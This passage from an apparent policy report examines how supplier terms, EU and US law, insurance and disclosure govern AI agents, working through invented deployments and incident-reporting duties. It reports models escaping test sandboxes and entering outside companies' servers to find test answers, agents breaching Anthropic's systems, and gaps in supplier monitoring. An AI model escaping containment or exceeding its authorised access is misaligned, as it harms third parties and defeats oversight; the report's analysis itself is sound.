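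Anthropic sets something close to an engineering standard for equipment that can injure people and acts on Claude's output without human approval. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic. Limits on variables such as speed, pressure and dose must come from the equipment itself or a controller independent of the model. Few of the binding laws covered so far are this specific about what an agent may control.

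### Who answers for an agent's actions

The clauses on agents are short. Anthropic's policy requires users to make sure that the agents they build or deploy comply with it, including when those agents use tools and browsers. Google makes the builder "solely responsible" for an agent's actions, for its access to data and systems, and for supervising it in live use.

These clauses assign blame between the contracting parties but contain little about how to build a safe agent. The policies don't require a builder to test its scaffold, keep a log, or limit an agent to the permissions it needs. A builder could give an agent full control of a customer's live database without violating any of the policies, as long as the database wasn't part of a restricted use.

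Google adds one rule that does affect design, barring builders from automatically bypassing requests for human confirmation. If Gemini pauses for confirmation before placing an order, the builder can't set the scaffold to answer yes every time. This limits the kind of unattended background work that Breeze allows, but it helps only when the model pauses for confirmation.

OpenAI has further rules for particular products. *Using Operator in line with our policies* prohibits users of ChatGPT agent from concealing AI's role in a task. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* lists a separate policy for business agents, so a builder should check which documents cover the product it is using.

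### What builders pass on, and who pays

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make a builder responsible for all activity under its account, and its own users may use the service only in line with Anthropic's policies. The builder must also warn those users not to rely on factual statements in the output without checking them. In practice, a builder copies the supplier's restrictions into its own terms. (For the EU Act, a ban copied this way keeps an agent out of the high-risk category only if the builder's marketing is consistent with it.)

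The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement similarly barred customers from permitting their end users to violate OpenAI's policies. A revised agreement took effect in January 2026 (ConductAtlas, 2026). If HubSpot had signed the 2025 version unchanged and the wholesaler let Breeze reject job applicants without review, HubSpot could be in breach over something it never saw. A company of HubSpot's size has probably negotiated its own terms.

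The liability clauses favour the supplier. Both agreements generally limit what either side can recover to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. Suppose a small builder pays $3,000 a month, and a faulty new model version causes its agent to reverse the wrong fees at a bank. The bank loses $500,000 and claims it from the builder. The builder could normally recover at most $36,000 from the supplier, and would first have to show that the supplier was at fault. That is difficult because Anthropic, for example, sells its output "as is" and doesn't promise accuracy.

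Under the 2025 agreement, a customer had to cover third-party claims against OpenAI related to the customer's application, and the 12-month limit didn't apply. If a builder's agent wrecked another company's database and that company sued OpenAI, the builder might have to pay for OpenAI's defence. A five-person builder may well be unable to pay, which would make this protection worth little to OpenAI. Anthropic requires customers to cover third-party claims that concern the customer's data or a use that broke Anthropic's policy. Both suppliers cover intellectual property claims against customers, with exceptions.

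A builder of a high-risk system will need more than this from its supplier, and must get it through the written agreement that the EU Act requires.

### Open-weight licences

A builder can avoid most of these terms by downloading an open-weight model. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, is among the stricter licences for such models. A builder that distributes a product containing the model must include the licence and display "Built with Llama". An attached policy bans many of the uses that the API suppliers ban, and also bans operating critical infrastructure or heavy machinery where this risks death or injury. It also requires builders to tell end users about known dangers of their system. The licence gives companies based in the EU no rights to the multimodal Llama 4 models, although they can use someone else's product that contains one.

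The policy has no general rule that a person must review hiring or credit decisions. If a builder breaks the licence, Meta can terminate it, and the builder must then delete the model. But Meta can't shut the model off itself, because it runs on the builder's computers. Meta also doesn't see the prompts, so it would have to discover the breach some other way and then go to court.

Other open-weight licences are much less restrictive. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no list of forbidden uses, and added a short policy that essentially requires users to obey the law. Alibaba has released many Qwen models under the same licence. The Apache copyright grant is irrevocable as long as the user follows the licence's conditions, which mostly concern notices and attribution. A builder can therefore avoid OpenAI's human-review rule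 by running the older gpt-oss models. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading ones, which matters for difficult tasks but perhaps not for sorting job applications.

### How suppliers enforce their terms

An API supplier can monitor its own service. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, automated systems scan Gemini API traffic for violations, and authorised staff can review projects that keep looking suspicious. Google keeps prompts, context and outputs for 55 days for this purpose. If Google finds a problem, it may email the builder, limit or suspend the builder's access, and as a last resort close the builder's access to the API and other Google services. A suspended builder can appeal.

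Anthropic can suspend a customer when it reasonably believes that the customer or one of its users is breaking the rules, and it isn't liable for losses the suspension causes. It can also ask customers for information to verify how they use the service.

The suppliers' own reports show that they act against criminals and spies. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that it had banned accounts behind an extortion campaign that used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations. In November 2025 it described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used the same product against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them.

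These figures count hacking and propaganda operations, but most builders present a different problem. The figures don't show, for example, whether a supplier has ever suspended a recruitment company for skipping human review. Google explains its enforcement steps but gives no totals for them. Builders may mostly comply, or suppliers may settle matters by email. Suppliers also probably rarely find out about breaches.

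Suppliers can monitor only the text that reaches them. They can detect a request for malware in that text, but human review takes place afterwards, in the builder's software or at a manager's desk. If Claude ranks forty applicants, the supplier can see the ranking but can't tell whether the manager opened a single file. The supplier could ask for evidence of review, but the traffic wouldn't show which builders to ask. Suppliers are therefore least able to enforce the rules that matter most for agents making ordinary business decisions.

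### Traffic the supplier doesn't see

Large customers can be harder to monitor than small ones. An older version of Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* limits the logging of prompts for abuse to customers without an invoiced billing account, and lets those customers request an exemption. Invoiced accounts typically belong to bigger businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered not to store prompts for approved business customers. A hospital or bank may need this because it can't leave records on someone else's servers. Automatic filters can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but without stored prompts the supplier can't go back over weeks of traffic and notice that many harmless-looking steps added up to an attack.

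Anthropic's policy also binds people who reach Claude through a cloud provider, but enforcement then depends partly on the provider, which may be the only company that can see what they do. Amazon, for example, has told customers of Bedrock, its service for renting models, that it doesn't share their prompts with the companies that made the models.

Illicit resale hides the customer altogether. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. Some of the access came through commercial proxy services, one of which ran over 20,000 accounts at once. Closing one account does little against a reseller of that size. Anthropic now explicitly forbids services that route requests through consumer subscriptions, and OpenAI requires platforms to get approval before giving others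 direct access to its models. Honest intermediaries will apply for approval, but these terms are unlikely to stop resellers that were already breaking the rules.

### A supplier's interests, and terms that change

A supplier that suspends a builder loses the builder's fees, possibly to a competitor. Nine of the 30 agents in the 2025 catalogue by Staufer and colleagues let customers choose among models from different companies, so a builder that dislikes one supplier's rules can often switch without rewriting its product. All three suppliers also reserve the right to make exceptions. OpenAI can approve otherwise prohibited uses for particular partners, Anthropic can adjust its restrictions for government customers, and Google can make an exception where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harm.

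Suppliers sometimes give up revenue to restrict how their models are used. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. But that was a public dispute about uses the company's leadership cared deeply about. The builder of a recruitment agent with a careless approval step is unlikely to attract as much attention, and suspending a large business platform over it would also cut off thousands of customers who had done nothing wrong.

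The rules change over time. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* limited the high-risk requirements to output meant for consumers and excluded dealings between businesses. A company selling recruitment software to employers could plausibly have concluded that the requirements did not apply to it. The current policy has no such limit, so the same company is now clearly covered. Anthropic can change its commercial terms on 30 days' notice, or immediately if the law changes.

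OpenAI once reviewed customers' applications before they went live, which is about as close to licensing as a private contract gets. OpenAI's change log shows that it stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022 and stopped requiring them to register their applications that November. Individual review would have been hard to keep up as the number of applications grew, but ending a licensing regime set by law would have required a public decision.

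Builders can also miss a change to a provider's terms. The documentation of Databricks, a data platform, includes a November 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies*. A builder who checked only that copy wouldn't know that the human-review rule now covers actions as well as decisions.

These terms give little protection to people outside the contract. If an employer skips the review that Anthropic requires, a rejected applicant generally can't enforce the requirement, because the contract is between Anthropic and its customer. A company whose database an agent has deleted generally can't enforce the terms either. It might cite the usage policy as evidence of what a careful builder would have done, but it would still need a separate legal claim. Anthropic's terms also send most disputes with its customers to private arbitration, so courts will have few chances to interpret "meaningfully review".

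### Why speed counts in the suppliers' favour

Despite these weaknesses, suppliers can act much faster than regulators. After detecting the state-sponsored hacking campaign in September 2025, Anthropic spent about ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it identified them and warning the organisations affected. EU authorities had not announced any enforcement action under the AI Act by April 2026, more than a year after its first prohibitions took effect. A supplier can also add a filter that changes what its model will do for all customers at once, including those in countries with no AI law, so it doesn't need to find every offender.

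Contract terms are useful, and I expect them to work best against misuse that shows up in the supplier's traffic and that the supplier has its own reasons to stop. Hacking, for example, shows up in the traffic, embarrasses the supplier and can prompt governments to act against it. Skipped reviews and excessive permissions don't show up there, and the supplier has no such reasons to stop them. A regulator that could ask a deployer for its logs would be slower, but it could find these failures in the deployer's own records.

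### Insurance

Insurers might make builders more careful, without a new law, by charging more to cover risky agents. So far, part of the market has moved towards excluding AI risks instead. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove claims arising from generative AI from general liability cover. Two months earlier, the *Financial Times* had reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were seeking regulators' permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. A builder should check whether its existing policy covers an agent's mistakes.

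Specialist firms have started to sell the missing cover. Since 2025, Armilla has offered policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay out when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for agents with an audit against a standard it helped to create. Such insurance could give builders a financial reason to test their products, but the market is young. Insurers have little past data for setting agent premiums, so they have to rely on what builders can show about their agents' safety.

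### What builders publish about their agents

The best evidence on publicly available safety information is *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue by Staufer and colleagues. They started with 95 candidates found through AI-assisted searches and included the 30 that met their criteria. Each product had to meet their tests for agency, be publicly available, be usable without programming, and be able to do general work. It also needed at least one sign of significance: 10,000 or more searches, 20,000 or more GitHub stars, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that had joined one of several transparency or safety initiatives.

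Seven researchers then recorded 45 facts about each agent, or 1,350 in total, covering its legal background, technical design, autonomy, interactions with other systems, and safety. They used only public material and didn't test the agents. A second person checked every entry. The companies had four weeks to suggest corrections, and only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments.

The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Most of these gaps were in safety, evaluation and social impact, which had eight fields per agent. Of those 240 fields, 135 were empty.

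| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Business workflow platforms | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat products with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |

For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there was no information on testing by outsiders. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a system card (a safety document) that covered the agent itself and not only the model. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, these four were also the only ones among 13 highly autonomous agents to disclose any safety evaluation of the agent.

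All four come from companies that train their own frontier models, as do the three products with documented outside testing (Claude, ChatGPT and Codex). Builders that depend on someone else's model tended instead to point to data security and privacy certificates, which show that a company protects customers' records but not how its agent behaves when a tool returns something unexpected. HubSpot had an outside firm, PacketLabs, test Breeze for security weaknesses, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results. They also found no documented way to stop a running Breeze agent.

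The comparison isn't entirely fair to builders. The researchers recorded only information about the agent, so HubSpot got no credit for anything OpenAI had published about the underlying model. That was sensible, because an agent's dangers depend heavily on its tools and permissions. But a platform whose customers configure their own agents can't publish one test result that holds for all of them. Training a model also doesn't make a company open about safety. Moonshot AI, which trains its own, tied with Manus for the least safety information of any company in the catalogue, with one field out of eight.

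Disclosure to the public and to affected people was also limited. For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documentation that the agent tells people by default that they are dealing with AI. Business platforms generally left this to their customers. The figure may have improved since, because Anthropic's policy now requires such a notice when an agent talks to outside users, and the EU Act's transparency rules have applied since August 2026. There appears to be no 2026 edition of the Index to confirm this.

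### What missing information can and can't tell a buyer

The Index uses "none found" when the researchers found no public information, and "none" when they confirmed that a test or safeguard didn't exist. Most of the headline numbers refer to "none found". A company may test its agents thoroughly but keep the results private, for instance because they would help attackers, or share them only with customers. OpenAI's 2025 agreement promised customers a copy of its security audits on request, but as confidential information.

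The numbers don't show that 25 agents went untested. The University of Cambridge's press account, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, describes developers as "withholding evidence" of their safety practices. The study can't support that claim, because some developers may have had no evidence to withhold.

The gaps still leave buyers such as the furniture wholesaler unable to tell from public documents whether a builder tested its agent carefully or tried it a few times and released it. A builder also loses very little by disclosing nothing, since buyers can't distinguish a careless company from a careful one that keeps its testing private. That weakens the argument that the market will reward safer agents.

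Some companies may also be disclosing results selectively. Nine of the 30 agents had published scores on tests of ability, but Staufer and colleagues found that many of these had no matching safety results. A company that can run and publish a benchmark of how well its agent fills in web forms could probably also publish how often the agent submits the wrong one. However, the sample is small, and because it misses most small builders, it can't support reliable conclusions about the five-person companies in these examples.

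A buyer such as the wholesaler could learn more by requesting the builder's test results under a confidentiality agreement. It could also ask which permissions the agent had during the tests and which model version it ran on. Results from an agent that could only read records would be little help in predicting how one that can delete them would behave.

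## Four deployments worked through, and where nothing applies

The answers to the six checks can change with a company's headcount, the way its agent makes payments, or one extra permission. The four companies here are invented, and each has customers or a site in both the EU and the United States. The EU AI Act's Article 5 prohibitions and its duty to support AI literacy among staff already apply to all four.

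### A start-up's personal agent with email and payment access

The start-up has 12 staff and 15,000 subscribers who pay €10 a month. Its agent runs on a Claude model through Anthropic's API, answers users' email and pays their bills with a saved card. Users reach it through a browser.

The start-up has never trained a model, so it isn't a frontier developer. Under the EU Act it is the agent's provider, and it must make sure that people who receive the agent's emails can tell they are dealing with AI. An advert promising that the agent will "handle anything" would probably make the agent high-risk, because a family could ask it to rank applicants for a nanny's job. The start-up would then have a provider's full duties from December 2027. It can avoid them by consistently ruling out the uses the Act lists as high-risk. The family would have no duties, because the Act exempts people who use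 AI for purely personal purposes.

The agent handles payments but has nothing to do with infrastructure. Entering a user's card details at a shop's checkout probably doesn't require a financial licence, since the start-up never holds the money. If the agent instead connected to users' bank accounts and started transfers itself, a change a programmer might make in a week, EU payments law would probably treat this as a payment initiation service. The start-up would then need authorisation, and DORA would apply to it.

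The agent makes no significant decisions about people. The GDPR still requires the start-up to keep the mail it handles secure, and Anthropic's terms require the agent to tell outsiders that it is AI. None of these rules sets a spending limit or makes the start-up measure how often the agent pays the wrong bill.

### A grid assistant that forecasts, then warns, then switches loads

The vendor has 80 staff and turnover of €14 million. It installs its software on the computers of two European electricity distributors, both designated as critical entities, and an American transmission company. The software calls an OpenAI model. The first version forecasts demand, the second also warns the control room of likely outages, and the third can disconnect customers to protect an overloaded line.

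The vendor is not a frontier developer in any version. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the forecasting version is not high-risk. The warning version matches one of the excluded examples, unless the vendor sells it to support shutdown decisions. The switching version is very probably high-risk, even if a person approves each switch, because it exists to prevent damage and can act on the equipment.

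The release date also matters. A switching version first sold before December 2027 could keep the exemption for older systems, but adding switching in 2028 would surely be a significant design change. The product can therefore change category while keeping its name. The lawyer Trevor Fitzpatrick raised this kind of difficulty in Law Society Gazette's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime 'challenging'* (2026).

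The Cyber Resilience Act covers the software because customers install it, and its main requirements also start in December 2027. NIS2 already binds the European distributors, and it would also bind the vendor if the vendor administered their systems remotely. In the United States, NERC's standards bind only the transmission company.

The agent doesn't evaluate individuals, so the laws on decisions about people don't apply. But OpenAI's usage policy requires a person to review high-stakes steps that affect access to essential services. If the distributor lets the agent disconnect a district at night with nobody watching, the vendor is probably breaching its contract, more than a year before the EU's oversight rules take effect.

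### A security firm whose agents probe other companies' systems

The security firm has 30 staff and revenue of $7 million. Software companies and banks hire it to find weaknesses in their systems. Its agents run on a Gemini model rented from Google. It also takes part in bug-bounty programmes, in which companies publish rules for outsiders testing their systems and pay them for the flaws they find.

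The firm hasn't trained a model, and its agents don't fit any of the Annex III uses. But if an agent sends a customer's staff fake emails to test their vigilance, the transparency rules arguably require the firm to design the agent to identify itself as AI, which would spoil the test.

NIS2 covers managed security services, including this kind of testing, but the firm is too small to fall under it. If it grew to 50 staff, it would have to manage its own security risks and report serious incidents. DORA requires testers who carry out the most demanding tests on banks to have, among other things, relevant expertise and professional indemnity insurance. For ordinary tests, the bank passes on its requirements by contract. The agents make no decisions about individuals.

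The most important document is the customer's written permission. American and European criminal law punishes people who intentionally enter computer systems without authorisation, so the firm needs to know exactly which systems it may test. That law is hard to apply to agents, because a prosecutor would have to show what a person intended when the agent went beyond the permitted systems on its own. Under Google's terms, the firm is responsible for what its agents do, but no AI law requires the firm to build the permission's limits into the software.

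### A manufacturer's purchasing agent on a fine-tuned open model

The manufacturer makes industrial pumps. It has 2,400 staff, revenue of $800 million, a head office in California and a factory in Germany. It downloaded a Qwen model from Alibaba, fine-tuned it with 10^22 operations on its own purchasing records, and wrote a scaffold that lets the model order parts worth up to $50,000 without approval. Only the company's purchasing staff use the system.

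The company whose agent buys bearings is the only one of the four whose status under frontier law is unclear. It is not covered under the own-compute reading, but under the cumulative reading it would fall in the upper tier if Alibaba's training run was large enough. It would then need a frontier AI framework and would have to send California regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use.

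The EU's test is easier to apply. The fine-tuning falls below even the lower fallback threshold, so the manufacturer hasn't become the provider of a new model. The manufacturer is still both provider and deployer of the agent, and it must make sure suppliers' staff can tell they are dealing with AI.

Buying parts is not an Annex III use, but the annex's employment area covers "access to self-employment", so the agent could become high-risk if it chose freelance welders for factory repairs. From January 2027, California's privacy rules also cover decisions about independent contractors made without real human involvement. Restricting the agent to buying goods would avoid both problems.

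NIS2 lists machinery makers, so the German factory already has cybersecurity duties. No sector regulator supervises the purchasing itself. The Qwen model's Apache licence doesn't restrict how the company uses the model, so the supplier can't require a person to approve large orders.

### The results

| Deployment | Frontier law | EU law today | EU law from December 2027 | Sector rules | Contract |
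|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal agent | None | AI disclosure; GDPR | High-risk if the start-up leaves listed uses open | None for card payments; payments law and DORA for bank transfers | Anthropic requires AI disclosure |
| Grid assistant, forecasting | None | Vendor: Cyber Resilience Act reporting. Distributor: NIS2 and CER duties | Vendor: secure design and updates | NERC standards for the American operator | Few specific limits |
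| Grid assistant, warning | None | Same | Same; high-risk if sold to support shutdown decisions | Same | Few specific limits |
| Grid assistant, switching | None | Same | Very probably high-risk, with the vendor as provider | Same, with stricter controls for higher-impact systems | OpenAI requires human review of high-stakes steps |
| Security agents | None | No duty to test or limit them; firm too small for NIS2 | No change | DORA conditions for the most demanding bank tests | Customer's permission; Google's terms |
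| Purchasing agent | None, or upper-tier duties on the cumulative reading | AI disclosure; NIS2 | High-risk if it selects freelancers | None for buying parts | Licence doesn't restrict use |

### One serious incident at each company

Suppose that each agent then fails badly in 2026.

| Agent | What happens | Who must report, and to whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal agent | It emails 300 users' tax documents to strangers and pays 150 forged invoices | The start-up, to the data protection authority and probably to the affected users | 72 hours for the authority; without undue delay for users |
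| Grid assistant | It disconnects a European district, and 30,000 homes lose power for four hours | The distributor, to its NIS2 authority and, if its CER duties have begun, its CER authority | First reports within 24 hours; a fuller NIS2 report within 72 hours; final reports within about a month |
| Security agent | It strays from a customer's systems into a Dutch payroll company's and copies 5,000 workers' records | The payroll company, to the employers it serves; the employers, to the data protection authority | Without undue delay; then 72 hours |
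| Purchasing agent | It cancels 60 orders by mistake, and a small foundry closes for two weeks | Nobody | No deadline |

The start-up has to report the leaked documents but, because it isn't a licensed payment company, not the forged invoices. State breach laws, whose deadlines vary, may also apply for American users. Users can dispute the payments with their card issuers, which may reply that the users authorised the agent to pay.

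The grid vendor has nothing to report today, because a bad decision by the agent isn't a security incident under the Cyber Resilience Act. From December 2027, the AI Act would require it to report a disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, but only if the disruption was "serious and irreversible". The distributor restored power in four hours, so the vendor might not have to report the outage even then. If the outage caused a death, the vendor would have ten days to report it.

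The payroll breach is reportable even though no person carried it out. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that the analysis under EU and UK data protection law is the same without a human attacker. But the payroll company has to discover the breach before it can report it. The security firm's contract probably requires it to tell its own customer, but no general reporting rule clearly requires it to warn the payroll company.

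The purchasing agent used a valid account to send properly completed cancellations. NIS2 covers the manufacturer, but it defines an incident as an event that compromises data or a service, which is hard to argue here. The foundry can make a claim under its supply contract. No regulator would learn what happened unless someone reported it voluntarily.

None of the four incidents would meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, so California wouldn't require the companies that trained the models to report them either. Most of the binding deadlines here apply to organizations because they hold personal data or run an essential service. Causing the damage generally isn't enough to trigger a deadline, so builders have few reporting duties of their own.

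### Cathedral's agents in Anthropic's business systems

The invented security firm has a close real counterpart in Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI security tools. In October 2026, Cathedral's agents reached Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). The company ran the agents under Anthropic's bug-bounty programme.

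According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which draws on the *Washington Post*, the researchers reached meeting records, details of pay and job offers, and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that they had accessed limited parts of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including some customers' contact details. It said the researchers hadn't reached customers' conversations with Claude, its AI systems' code or its model weights. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off their access the same day.

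If Cathedral rented its models, its legal position would be much like the security firm's. It would have no frontier duties, its agents wouldn't be high-risk, and no sector regulator would supervise the test. The bounty programme's rules would be the main specific limit on what the agents could do.

Anthropic accuses Cathedral of not fully following those rules, not disclosing everything it did, and overstating the national-security implications. Cathedral says it kept access to data to a minimum. A regulator with powers over the test could compare both companies' logs, but no AI regulator has an obvious reason to ask Cathedral for its logs.

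Anthropic told federal officials about the intrusion. It may also have had duties to data protection authorities if the records included people in Europe. Those duties could depend partly on whether Cathedral stayed within its permission, because a data breach normally involves unauthorised access. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer at Cognition, reviewed the draft report at the *Post*'s request. According to 凤凰网, he thought the findings were significant and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better.

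The case is a reasonable argument for letting outsiders test companies with agents, since Anthropic closed the access and found no sign that anyone else had used it. But such testing depends heavily on the tester's restraint, because a less careful firm could run the same kind of agent and copy far more before anyone noticed.

### The tests that reached outside companies

Frontier developers also caused similar intrusions in 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered Hugging Face's servers to find answers to a security test. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. Nine days later Anthropic said systems it was testing had hacked into three outside companies undetected, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems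 hacked other* (2026). Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test. Google confirmed a similar case, which The Indian Express covered in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

The Record reports that Anthropic had unintentionally left its models a route to the internet, and that the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. OpenAI's models instead broke out of their isolated environment. OpenAI said it learned of the intrusion only after Hugging Face disclosed it. But it later acknowledged in a report that staff had seen models escaping in late May and let the evaluation continue, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

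The European Commission gained enforcement powers over GPAI models on 2 August. Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reports that the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia later that month. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* describes questions about protecting models from theft, giving outside evaluators access and acting on their recommendations, and monitoring models after release.

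OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, as Constantin (2026) reported in October in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month or slip to January, and could end in fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission also wanted to know whether the models had affected any organisations based in the EU.

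### Whether the developers had to report

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice gives signatories fixed deadlines of two to 15 days, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Lawyers disagree about whether these duties cover a model that its developer is still testing.

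The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but not real-world testing. MLex (2026) reports uncertainty about cases where a model escapes from a supposedly contained test. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

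The exemption seems stronger for the unreleased model. The Act uses "testing in real-world conditions" to mean a planned trial outside a laboratory, so an accidental escape doesn't fit the phrase well. But if GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, OpenAI would have had continuing duties for it. The release date matters because most of the Act's duties for GPAI models begin only when a provider places a model on the EU market, according to a legal commentary in 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026).

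OpenAI filed a serious incident report, although Hennis (2026) questions whether it had to in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company filed no formal report on a later security incident known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with OpenAI. According to Euractiv, the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported.

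### Whether a builder would have faced the same questions

If the 30-person security firm had caused the Hugging Face intrusion with agents running on its rented Gemini model, the AI Office would have had little reason to send it the same questions. The firm doesn't provide a GPAI model, so Article 55 doesn't require it to assess systemic risk, give outside evaluators access or report to the AI Office.

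A national authority would be the more likely regulator, since 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms that national authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems. But this agent isn't high-risk, so the authority would have few rules to enforce. It could ask about transparency, prohibited practices and AI literacy, but these have little to do with why the agent entered someone else's servers.

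The AI Office, the regulator with the strongest powers, could question Google about the model instead. Google could describe its own tests and monitoring, but it had seen only part of the system, because the security firm wrote the scaffold, chose the permissions and decided how to contain the agent.

Outside AI law, the builder's position would be much closer to OpenAI's. California could bring a claim like the one it has filed against OpenAI. Hugging Face could sue, police could investigate whether anyone at the firm had committed a crime, and Google could suspend the firm's access. All of this would happen after the intrusion, and much of it would depend on someone tracing the agent to the firm. OpenAI confirmed its responsibility five days after Hugging Face first raised the alarm. A small firm with no public safety commitments might have less reason to come forward.

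OpenAI and Anthropic had to explain their containment and testing to a regulator, and the builder probably wouldn't have to. But by early December the Commission had only sent questions and received answers. It had not opened a formal investigation of either company, and the research exemption might still defeat its case.

### A comparison of six regimes

A wider comparison by Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (October 2026), found a similar gap. It scored how far six regimes reach into an AI system: the EU AI Act, India's data protection law, US federal and state law, China's administrative rules, the AI risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, and the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001.

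One paper applies each regime to MedScan AI, an invented product that reads chest X-rays, drafts referrals and, in some Indian clinics, orders follow-up tests without a doctor. The paper divides the product into eight layers: source data, retrieval, model, output, memory, agent, action and feedback. The agent layer holds delegated authority and chains steps together, and the action layer orders tests or books appointments.

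Each regime received a score from 0 to 3 for each layer. A 0 means no provision covers the layer, and a 1 means it is covered only indirectly or through voluntary guidance. A 2 means a general duty covers the layer, and a 3 means a specific, enforceable duty is aimed at it.

Source data and the model each averaged 2.3, the action layer 0.8 and the agent layer 0.3. Only two of the six regimes scored above zero on the agent layer. The NIST framework mentions agents, and the ISO standard lists autonomy as a factor in assessing risk. Both are voluntary, and without them the agent layer averages zero, so the book's headline figure slightly overstates how far the law covers agents.

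The scores are Darapaneni and colleagues' reading of the rules, as they acknowledge, and some seem too low. They give the EU Act a 1 for actions, even though they cite its duties on human oversight and on deployers. These are general, enforceable duties for high-risk systems, so the Act would earn a 2 on the book's scale. That change would raise the action average to 1.0 but leave the agent layer unchanged.

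The choice of laws also affects the result. The EU's entry covers only the AI Act and omits NIS2 and DORA, which matter for the grid assistant and for banks. A single medical product can't represent every kind of agent, and averaging a 0-to-3 ranking treats the steps between scores as equal. The table that explains the scores in words also omits ISO/IEC 42001, whose score is explained elsewhere in the chapter. The comparison therefore supports a general pattern better than it supports any exact number.

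Its most useful idea is a test for systems that are "compliant yet ungoverned" at a particular layer. A system meets the test if it satisfies every rule that applies, no rule imposes a duty specific to that layer, and harm can start there that the rules would neither prevent nor record. The manufacturer's purchasing agent meets it at the action layer. The company could comply with the transparency rules, NIS2 and its software licence and still close the foundry without any authority finding out.

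### Deployments with no advance duty

An advance duty here means a binding legal duty to test an agent's decisions, limit its permissions or arrange supervision before it starts work. Across the EU and American rules covered by the six checks, no such duty turned up for these kinds of deployment:

- Internal agents that order goods, change prices or manage stock at companies without a sector regulator, as long as they don't evaluate people.
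- Agents that change code, databases or servers at companies outside NIS2, even when they can reach other companies' systems.
- Security-testing agents from firms below the NIS2 size threshold, apart from special cases such as DORA's most demanding bank tests. The firm needs permission to test, but no rule says how it must keep the agent within that permission.
- Consumer agents that spend money through a saved card without holding funds or starting bank transfers. The provider has to disclose that the agent is AI and protect personal data, but it can leave spending unlimited.
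- Agents that run equipment for small infrastructure operators that fall outside NIS2 and that no government has designated as critical, where no other sector rule applies.

These categories depend on what the agent does, so a small change in its tasks can move it out of them. The purchasing agent may become high-risk when it selects a freelancer, and the consumer agent may need a licensed operator when it starts a bank transfer. But the manufacturer could raise its agent's limit from $50,000 to $5 million per order without taking on a new duty, because its answers to all six checks would stay the same.

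## Who should carry the missing duties

Suppose lawmakers wanted someone to check the pump manufacturer's purchasing agent before it could place a $5 million order. Three approaches have serious defenders. Lawmakers could give the job to the company that trained the model, regulate purchasing by agents regardless of which model they run on, or divide the work among the companies that shaped the agent.

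### Binding the largest developers

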